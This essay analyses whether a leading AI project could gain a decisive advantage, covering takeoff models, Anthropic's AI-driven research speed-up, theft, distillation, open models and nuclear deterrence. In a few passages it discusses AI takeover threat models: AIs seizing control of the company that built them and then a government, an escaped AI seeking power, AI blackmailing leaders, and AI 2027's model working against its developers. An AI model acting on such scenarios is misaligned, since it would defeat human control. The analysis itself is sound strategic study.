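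If the lead in ideas is what counts, the leader's share of progress matters a great deal. Kokotajlo guessed that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a corporation a decisive advantage. In the ten-year example, a leader that discovers and hoards 30 percent of the new ideas gains about 6,450, more than twice what it needs. But if the second project discovers and hoards 20 percent, the leader is only about 2,250 ideas ahead of it and falls short. So his guess may be right if the other projects publish what they find, and wrong if the runner-up is nearly as productive and just as secretive.

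Kokotajlo did not replace his estimate of 30 percent or more with a new one, and the old figure should no longer be quoted as his view. When a commenter said that the core claim had survived, he agreed that a gradual takeoff "can still" lead to a decisive advantage. But he thought the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, since the more widely progress is shared, the more strongly speed works against the leader. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough during a gradual takeoff, and that leads of this length are common today.

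He also thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change, because spying and leaks depend partly on people, who may not speed up as much as the technology does. He was unsure whether this would offset the automatic shrinking of the lead.

### Would thirty years have been enough?

The retraction does not cover the historical premise, which has its own problems. One reader objected to the example of Germany in 1939 because its army depended on international trade and supply networks that did not exist in 1910. Until 1941, for example, Germany got goods from the Soviet Union that tsarist Russia could not have supplied.

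Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, and could then have used the industry there. Failing that, it could have spent a year or two reorganising its economy and conquered the world afterwards. The reader answered that Europe would fall as fast as the German tanks could arrive, but that Germany did not have enough fuel and munitions in reserve to complete the conquest. Nor could the Europe of 1910 have produced enough fuel and steel of the necessary quality. Kokotajlo then conceded that he might be wrong and called himself "just an armchair general".

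The reader's objection seems right to the extent that advanced weapons need advanced suppliers, and it also applies to AI. A project may be far ahead in software but still depend on suppliers who are not ahead for its chips, electricity and machine parts. Until it can make these things itself or force others to provide them, its suppliers can stop it by refusing to sell.

The same reader mentioned the American invasion of Afghanistan, which ended in political defeat despite an overwhelming American advantage in almost everything. The serious weapons in the country were mostly left over from the war against the Soviet Union, which had ended in 1989. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but was not sure what it implied about AI. It is at least a reason to doubt that an Elo rating for winning wars also measures the ability to rule afterwards, which a unipolar outcome requires.

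His naval examples support the claim that a thirty-year lead would have been a great advantage, but they do not make it any more likely that somebody could have got one. A new type of warship made older fleets obsolete, but every country with good enough shipyards could then start building the new type, and the arms race began again. A further difficulty since 1945 is that a country with nuclear weapons may be able to deter a much more advanced one.

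### States and companies

The thirty-year figure comes from countries that were already a sizeable part of the world. Another commenter pointed out that it doesn't apply to something that starts much smaller. A project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about one hundred-thousandth of the world economy, and would have to double in size about seventeen times to match the whole. A theory of how such a project could dominate the world has to explain most of those doublings, which a comparison between great powers doesn't do.

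Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed largely about how big an actor would have to be to pull ahead of the rest. Kokotajlo's review quotes Christiano as saying it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead of others technologically". He thought such a power might eventually be able to win a war easily, and that the time needed to gain such a lead would tend to shrink as progress accelerated. He did not think the same of companies. He argued that a company with more computing power than all others combined would already have to account for a large fraction of the world's spending, which would make it more like a coalition of states than a project.

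Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* offers a guess at the rest of Christiano's reasoning. The runners-up will have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they can fight back fairly effectively. They will soon reach the leader's current level, and although the leader will have moved further ahead by then, they will still be only a short time behind. On this reading, even Christiano would expect a single power to emerge quickly if somebody dropped an AI capable of improving itself into today's world, because nobody else would have anything close to it.

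Kokotajlo replied that small entities often gain control of large ones. He thought a corporation might take over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than war, with the help of advanced technology and "maybe some skullduggery". He usually imagined that AIs the corporation had built or bought would have taken over the corporation first.

Kokotajlo's favourite precedent was Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 and ruled it three years later. Kokotajlo estimated that Cortés arrived with less than one hundred-thousandth of the region's income and population, though he warned that such numbers were guesses. The comparison leaves out the many thousands of local allies who fought alongside the Spaniards, and the smallpox that killed much of the population. Both make the Spaniards' technology less impressive, but the allies may make the example more relevant, because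 an AI company could find allies too.

If Kokotajlo is right about capture, a company could gain control of a major power by being better at influencing its own government than the government is at resisting, even if the company isn't stronger than the rest of the world. There is no obvious way to express that advantage as a number of years. Christiano agreed that a major power might be able to dominate the others. To do so, it would still need a large lead over them.

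Kokotajlo admitted he was confused because his model seemed to contradict his reading of history. In the model, a large lead is hard to keep when progress is shared, but he thought rapid takeovers had happened many times and power had become more and more concentrated. Perhaps many of those takeovers depended on things the model leaves out, such as alliances.

### How much AI research AI does in 2026

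The automatic shrinking of a lead matters less to a project that makes most of its own progress. A company whose AI did most of its research, and which kept the results secret, would depend much less on the wind in Kokotajlo's analogy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on how much of its research is done by AI.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates tasks from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without any human in the loop. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervised. In more than 90 percent of the work, AI was at least doing large parts under close human direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic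 measured.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Anthropic had Claude models rate about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. The exact percentages therefore deserve some suspicion, but such a steep rise probably reflects a real change.

The index measures how much of the work AI does, while Kokotajlo's model depends on where the ideas come from and who else can use them. A company whose AI leads every task might still get 90 percent of its ideas from published papers, while another might use no AI in its research and keep all its discoveries secret.

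Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that makes capabilities improve twice as fast as they otherwise would. In August 2026 the company reported that the acceleration was still less than twofold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a review of that report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR saw the unredacted version and calculated from its figures that progress was already 1.97 times faster.

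METR also spent 11 weeks investigating research inside Anthropic and published its results on 5 November. According to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zinner adds that on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had judged with some uncertainty that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

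The doubling is an uncertain estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and harder-to-measure work may not have sped up as much. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

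Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect, estimating in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because individual gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount. People also still limit what the AI can do. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites an Anthropic study in which AI agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input.

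Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, though Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion.

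Even a real doubling is far from the 10- to 100-fold speed-up that Kokotajlo assumed, and its effect on Anthropic's lead depends on whether other companies have sped up too. If every company has become twice as fast, a hoard of ideas that used to give a one-year lead now gives six months. If only Anthropic has sped up, from 100 ideas a year to 200, it gains 100 ideas on its rivals each year and would take thirty years to build a lead of 3,000. The lead would grow much faster if Anthropic alone kept accelerating, but METR's investigation covered only one company, so it doesn't show whether others are accelerating too.

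There is clearer evidence that Anthropic is keeping something from its competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who feared that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He evidently believes that Anthropic knows things that at least some of its competitors do not.

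*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that the investigation also included three internal models that were better than any available to the public. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) Unreleased models like these make it hard to judge leads by comparing products. In March 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 Elo points of one another, based on votes by users. With a gap that small, people would prefer the first of these models to the fourth only about 53 percent of the time. But those ratings covered models that users could try, and each company may have something better in private. Anthropic could have many secrets and still have hardly any lead if the other companies have discovered the same ones.

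## How can theft, leaks and copying spread what one project built?

A project that keeps its discoveries secret can still lose them through theft, departing staff or distillation. Rivals can also read what the leader publishes, download what it releases, or make the same discovery themselves, perhaps because they have heard it is possible. What a rival gains varies greatly from one channel to another.

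| Channel | What the rival gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The finished model, ready to run | Computing power, and usually the knowledge of how to train the next model |
| Insiders and departing staff | Methods, plans and practical skill, including knowledge of what failed | Computing power, and the model itself unless somebody takes that too |
| Distillation | Part of the model's ability | The weights, the training method, and any ability the leader doesn't sell |
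| Published methods | A recipe | The data, skill and computing power to follow it |
| Open release | The finished model, which everybody else gets too | Usually the training data, and whatever the developer holds back |
| Independent rediscovery | At most, the knowledge that it can be done | Everything else |

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model and train it further, but the weights don't show which data and experiments produced them. They are therefore of limited help in building the next model, and a thief without a research programme will soon have to steal again to keep up. But if the model is itself good at AI research, the thief can use copies of it to do that research, limited by the number of chips available to run them.

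In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. A theft by an intelligence service would probably be less public. The victim might not notice it or might prefer not to disclose it, so public reports are not a reliable measure of how often such thefts happen.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the think tank RAND, lists 38 ways of attacking the systems that hold a model's weights and describes five levels of security. Only the fifth should stop the most capable states when they make a theft a top priority, and RAND expected that level to take years of further investment. Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard in May 2025 that aimed to stop most criminal hackers and corporate spies, but its scope excluded sophisticated insiders and states that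 specifically target the company. Outsiders can't easily check how much any company's protection has improved since then, partly because a detailed description would also help thieves.

### People who know how

For more than a century, Britain tried to keep its industrial methods at home. A 1718 law forbade recruiting skilled workers for foreign countries, and later acts forbade exporting textile machinery. Parliament lifted the restrictions on workers in 1824 and on machinery in 1843, but by then both bans had failed many times. Kokotajlo describes them as an attempt at hoarding that failed because spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints and expertise past customs officials.

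Samuel Slater, the best-known emigrant, had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill. He sailed to America in 1789 with no blueprints, only what he remembered. By the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island, on machines of the kind that Richard Arkwright had patented in 1769. The bans may partly explain this 21-year lead, but America also lacked mechanics, capital and a cotton industry, so we can't tell how much the bans contributed.

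Kokotajlo argues that a whole economy leaks far more than an AI project does. This seems right about the number of people who know the secrets, since a country can't guard all its weavers. But he also thinks AI progress comes largely from a few gifted people who talk in person. If so, one person who resigns can take a large share of a project's knowledge with them. An important idea in AI may also be short enough to remember without notes.

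Employees who leave can take files as well as what they remember. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, with copying more than 500 confidential files while secretly working with Chinese companies. The files concerned the chips and software of Google's AI data centres, so they would have helped a rival train its own models, but they did not include a trained model.

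The Soviet atomic bomb is the best historical example of how much stolen methods can help. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was nearly a copy. It took four years because the Soviet Union still had to obtain uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. It started its first experimental reactor in December 1946 and its first production reactor in June 1948. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) cites estimates that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so spying saved it two or three years.

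A rival that steals AI methods might still lack the chips and electricity to use them, just as the Soviet Union still needed plutonium after Klaus Fuchs leaked the bomb design. Stolen weights are the finished product, so stealing them would be more like stealing a bomb that anyone could copy for free. The four years the Soviet Union took to test a bomb after Fuchs's leak are a good reason not to assume that a leaked method immediately makes two rivals equal, but they can't be used to estimate how long a thief with the weights would need.

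If AI comes to do most of a project's research, fewer employees may understand the work well enough to take it elsewhere. Leaks by employees would then matter less, and the weights would be much more valuable to steal.

### Distillation

Distillation uses the answers of a strong "teacher" model to train a cheaper "student", so it requires no break-in. Companies routinely do this with their own models. The dispute is over competitors who distill other companies' models covertly and against those companies' terms of service.

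Small-scale use of American models for this purpose was fairly open. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* summarises a Reuters investigation of more than 300 scientific papers, patents and other documents. In one of the papers, from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

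The 2026 accusations involve thousands of times as many answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies in February of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That month OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, and seven laboratories in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table counts exchanges, each a request and the model's answer.

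| Accused company | Exchanges claimed by Anthropic | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | disclosed in February 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | disclosed in February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | disclosed in February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
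| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | June to July 2026 |

The figure for Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, comes from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), which also names Xiaomi and SenseTime among the seven. The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods. If both are right, Alibaba made about 2.2 million exchanges a day for the eight weeks after 5 June. That rate is possible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day, but the later figure may also be higher because Anthropic had by then traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

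It is harder to say how much ability passed to the students. Many of the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning, the steps it works through before answering, because a student that reasons better improves at many tasks. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges contain little about either, and that the teacher's safeguards don't carry over. These are the company's findings about its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), which covers the agencies' 8 September advisory, notes that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

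A distiller can follow the leader closely. MiniMax was still collecting answers in early 2026 when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to that model. According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude to work on its training systems and to research model design, which is using the model as research labour rather than copying it. A leader that sells a model capable of AI research is therefore selling research labour to its rivals, and the sale helps them more as the model improves.

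The accused companies and their defenders dispute most of this. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. He calls distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime was on Anthropic's list three months later. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. Mediafax reports that Chinese officials told American officials in July that distillation is ordinary practice and that they were willing to act on proven theft. People in the Chinese industry attribute part of its progress to better algorithms and model designs.

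Anthropic has a stake in the argument because it supports controls on exporting chips to China. In February it argued that Chinese advances don't show the controls have failed, because they depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The volumes are its own count, and nobody outside the company can check them. Still, OpenAI has made similar complaints. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported its accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI linked more than 15,000 users to a campaign that had begun by July and attributed the core of it to people connected with Moonshot. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models by distillation. It seems safe to conclude that large-scale distillation took place, but it's much less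 clear that the followers would be far behind without it.

A leader can largely close this channel by not selling its best model. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. A leader can also defend the models it does sell. Infobae reports that Zhipu first targeted the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model on general sale, but found the defences too hard to get past and turned to an older model. Early evidence suggested that Anthropic's newest safeguards had cut the amount of harvested data by 90 to 99 percent.

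But the followers may have switched to learning from another company's model. IBTimes UK relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot then relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI's defences were looser. Nobody has published technical evidence for this. If the report is true, one company's precautions do little to keep an ability exclusive while a similarly strong competitor sells access to it.

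Copying Claude also exposed other organizations' secrets to Anthropic. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved the answers for training. Anthropic could therefore see internal code from Chinese state-owned companies and working passwords for a Russian government database.

### Published methods and rediscovery

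Ordinary publication may have done more than any other channel so far to spread what one project built. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. OpenAI built its GPT series on it, and by the end of 2022 its public products were well ahead of Google's. OpenAI also needed money, data and engineering to turn the published method into a lead.

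A company that publishes nothing still reveals what is possible whenever it releases a product. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, appeared four months later. By contrast, more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, matched GPT-4's ability.

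One likely reason for the difference is that matching GPT-4 meant training a huge model from scratch, while teaching a model to reason meant giving an existing model an extra stage of training that needed comparatively little computing power. An idea that needs little computing power is easy to rediscover once people know it works, because they can stop looking elsewhere and try many versions of it.

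DeepSeek may not have rediscovered the method behind R1 entirely on its own, since OpenAI says that DeepSeek harvested outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek then published R1's weights and an account of its training, so a method that OpenAI had kept to itself in September was available to everyone in January.

Rediscovery is also the only channel a leader can't close with better security. The leader can hide its results and keep its best models in-house, but if others start from the same published research and have similar chips, some of them will probably try the same next step. To stay ahead of them, the leader needs either a discovery they are unlikely to make or more resources for making discoveries.

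### Open release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download what a thief would otherwise have to steal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this as irreversible in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests. They can also run the model privately, adapt it, and rely on nobody else changing it.

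The projects furthest behind gain the most from open release. If the best open model is four months behind the leader, any project with enough computing power can immediately cut its own gap to four months. A runner-up that was already only two months behind gains nothing.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) argued that sharing science and code makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise advanced AI, so power ends up more widely spread. But sharing also makes the race closer. A project with a comfortable lead can pause to make its system safe. If everyone has the same code, a project that pauses for a month may lose its place, so each has a reason to take risks it would otherwise avoid. Bostrom thought more openness would mostly do good in the short and medium term, but was much less sure about the long term. He was more favourable to openness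 about safety techniques and a project's goals, which doesn't have the same drawback.

These two effects have different implications for who ends up in control. Openness takes away the human leader's chance of ruling alone, but a rushed project is more likely to lose control of its AI, which might then seek power for itself. Which effect is larger depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, so knowing the number of copies in circulation isn't enough to tell.

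### How far behind are the open models?

Open models give the best public measure of how fast ability spreads, because anyone can test them. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. To measure the lag, it combined results from many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open model and counted back to the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. An earlier Epoch study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

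The test is generous to open models. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from resampled data, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of these estimates. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag becomes six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That beats GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, but not Gemini 3 Pro, which scored more than 153 in November. Judged by score alone, Kimi was five months behind at release.

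Epoch warns that the true gap may be larger, because leading companies don't release all their best models and because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Developers of open models may work harder at the public tests. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's index, the four-month gap would be nearly eight months, but the paper used a different set of tests.

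AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has few such simulations.

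The gap between open and closed models may already have stopped narrowing. In April, two closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and AISI cautioned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. This is consistent with a lag of a few months if closed models improved a lot in that time. AISI and CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at offensive tasks. By 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks.

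These figures all measure the combined effect of every channel, including the followers' own research, so we can't tell from them how long the followers would take without distillation, or with stolen weights.

A model that is months behind can still do harm. Epoch used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users. A rival may need only an old copy to do damage, but may need something close to the current model to stop the leader from taking control.

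### Why a copy may not equalise power

Suppose a thief with a fifth of the leader's computing power steals the leader's model, and nobody steals anything afterwards. Both now have the same model, but the leader can run five times as many copies, carry out more experiments and train larger successors.

How fast the leader pulls away from the thief depends on how research progress scales with computing power. If progress is proportional to computing power, a thief with a fifth of the leader's computing power progresses a fifth as fast. After six months it has made as much progress as the leader makes in 1.2 months, so it is 4.8 months behind at the leader's pace. If progress rises only with the square root of computing power, the thief progresses 1/√5, or about 0.45, times as fast. After six months it has made as much progress as the leader makes in about 2.7 months, and is about 3.3 months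 behind.

More generally, with *k* times the computing power and progress proportional to computing power raised to the power *a*, the leader's advantage after *t* months is

t · (1 − k⁻ᵃ).

Both *a* = 1 and *a* = ½ are assumptions. The true relation may be different, and it may change as AI takes over more of the research. If ideas matter and chips hardly do, *a* is near zero and the copy stays nearly as good as the original. The example also leaves out what the thief learns from publications, which would reduce the gap, and any acceleration of the leader's research, which would increase it.

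The gap is wider when measured in the thief's own time. After the first six months, the thief needs another 24 months to reach the point the leader has already reached under the proportional rule, and about 7 under the square-root rule. If the thief can steal again at six months, the gap returns to zero. A thief that steals every six months is never more than 4.8 leader-months behind under the proportional rule, and is 2.4 behind on average. The leader's security after the first theft can therefore matter as much as the theft itself.

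Cheaper models may partly make up for the chip shortage. AISI estimated that a long run in its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison. These figures reflect advertised prices, not computing power, so they are weak evidence of how many copies a follower could run. Distillation at the largest scale also takes many chips, as Anthropic points out, so a shortage limits a rival's copying as well as its own research.

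*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025, contains a theft of this kind. In early 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American company's best model, which is already speeding up the company's research. The US government sends military and intelligence staff to prevent further thefts. China gathers its chips and researchers into one project but has less computing power, and by the autumn it is about two months behind. That is close enough to frighten the Americans, who have to decide whether to slow down when they find signs that their newest AI is working against them. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence that a theft would go this way, but it shows how a stolen copy can leave the leader ahead yet unable to wait without risking its lead.

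## What could stop a leader that nobody has copied?

A state whose AI is far better than anyone else's might still not end up in control, even if its rivals have failed to steal, distil or rediscover that AI. The rivals may have nuclear weapons, or may attack the state's AI programme before it produces results. The state also has to turn good software into weapons, factories or money, and it has to want to rule. A company in this position would also have to deal with its own government.

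### Nuclear deterrence

The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a huge lead in AI would give a state little military leverage over a nuclear-armed rival. The rival can destroy the leader's cities without first defeating its army, so it hardly matters how much AI has improved that army or the economy behind it. Fearon uses the example of North Korea, which has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a determined great power, but North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it fairly safe from invasion.

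Fearon compares wars between non-nuclear states to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. Conflicts between nuclear states are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state fighting for survival may outbid a strong one that only wants to expand.

This kind of deterrence requires second-strike forces, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive a surprise attack and let the victim retaliate. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe three ways AI might help a state overcome such forces. It might help the state find and destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks leaders use to order a launch, or improve missile defences enough to stop whatever the victim fires back.

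A first strike that destroys 95 percent of a rival's weapons is not good enough, because it would leave 20 of 400 warheads. A single submarine can carry as many as 200. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each one, the chance of sinking all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A 99 percent chance of sinking them all would require a 99.9 percent chance against each. This calculation assumes the ten attacks are independent, which they probably wouldn't be, since one good trick might hide several submarines at once.

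Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that even with AI, an attacker could not be nearly certain that a first strike on a rival's nuclear forces would work. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might detect their faint traces by combining data from thousands of sensors, but the defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Missile launchers on trucks are easier for AI to find because satellites already photograph much of the ground they drive over, but the defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive the trucks faster. Attacking the command networks may be the most promising approach, but Fearon points out that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

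Nobody can rehearse an attack on a rival's nuclear weapons against the real target. A US president who attacked China, relying on an AI to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon, would risk losing American cities if the AI was wrong. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success for a plan with thousands of untested steps.

The best argument that nuclear deterrence might not stop a leader comes from *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Pimpale (2026) argues there that a disarming strike has been out of reach mainly because it would cost too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can't afford to keep up. But AI might do most of the design, testing and paperwork that make military hardware expensive. If that cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while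 the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the rival couldn't afford to build enough missiles to keep up. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s a state with a large AI lead could build radar satellites to spot submarines' wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, but his example needs the price of interceptors to fall a hundredfold. A tenfold fall would only make an interceptor as expensive as a missile, though a much richer state might still win at equal prices. Even a tenfold saving looks ambitious on his own figures. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving,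 the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to fall by two thirds or more. Pimpale argues that much of that cost is white-collar work too, and that the parts are expensive mostly because of research and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

Fearon argues that a state facing a perfect missile shield could still deliver nuclear weapons by other means. It could smuggle small bombs into the leader's country in advance, as people do with drugs, or send them into ports on underwater drones. These measures might preserve deterrence, though they would make accidents and panics more likely.

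Whether the leader gets an opportunity depends on how fast each side works. *The Polarity Problem* models this with the time *a* that an attacker needs to develop an attack, the time *d* that the defender needs to develop its defence, and the time *l* by which the defender lags behind. In the simplest case, the attack is ready before the defence if

a < l + d.

Suppose the leader takes eight years to build its satellites and interceptors, and the rival starts on countermeasures a year later and needs four. The rival finishes three years before the leader. If AI shortens the leader's project to three years and the rival still needs four, the leader has two years in which it could strike before the countermeasures are ready.

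Here *l* can be shorter than the rival's full lag in AI, because netting and decoys don't require advanced AI. It depends more on when the rival notices the danger. Other states would see thousands of new satellites going up, but Winter-Levy warns that they might not see that the leader's AI had become much better at analysing pictures it already had. Very rapid progress of that kind is probably the most serious threat to deterrence, although the leader would still have to trust a system it could not test.

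Deterrence has other gaps. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. Threatening cities may also be a weak deterrent against an AI that has escaped human control, if it doesn't care about the people in them. And nuclear weapons don't automatically protect countries that have none. A leader might come to dominate all of those countries, including Brazil, but the world would still be multipolar if the leader couldn't overrule a handful of nuclear powers on anything they considered vital.

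### Sabotage and preventive war

States that fear for their deterrent could attack the leader's AI programme before it produces anything decisive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A rival might start by secretly interfering with model training, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. States that expect this response have little reason to make the bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

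The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction. But nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened, whereas a rival has to sabotage the leader's AI before it is powerful enough to make sabotage useless. The rival must therefore notice the danger in time, be able to do enough damage, and be willing to risk a war, and the leader must believe all of this. To make these conditions easier to meet, the proposal would have states make clear in advance what response a threatening project would provoke, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack on one need not kill many civilians.

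Rivals might not notice in time. Foreign governments can learn only so much from public reports if the leading project is as secretive as Anthropic. Spies might learn more, but even good intelligence may not lead to quick action. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay that sketches several endings to an AI race, notes that two years passed between a defector's disclosure of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme and the first foreign inspections. In one of the essay's stories, a leader whose project is discovered offers token concessions and uses the months it gains to finish.

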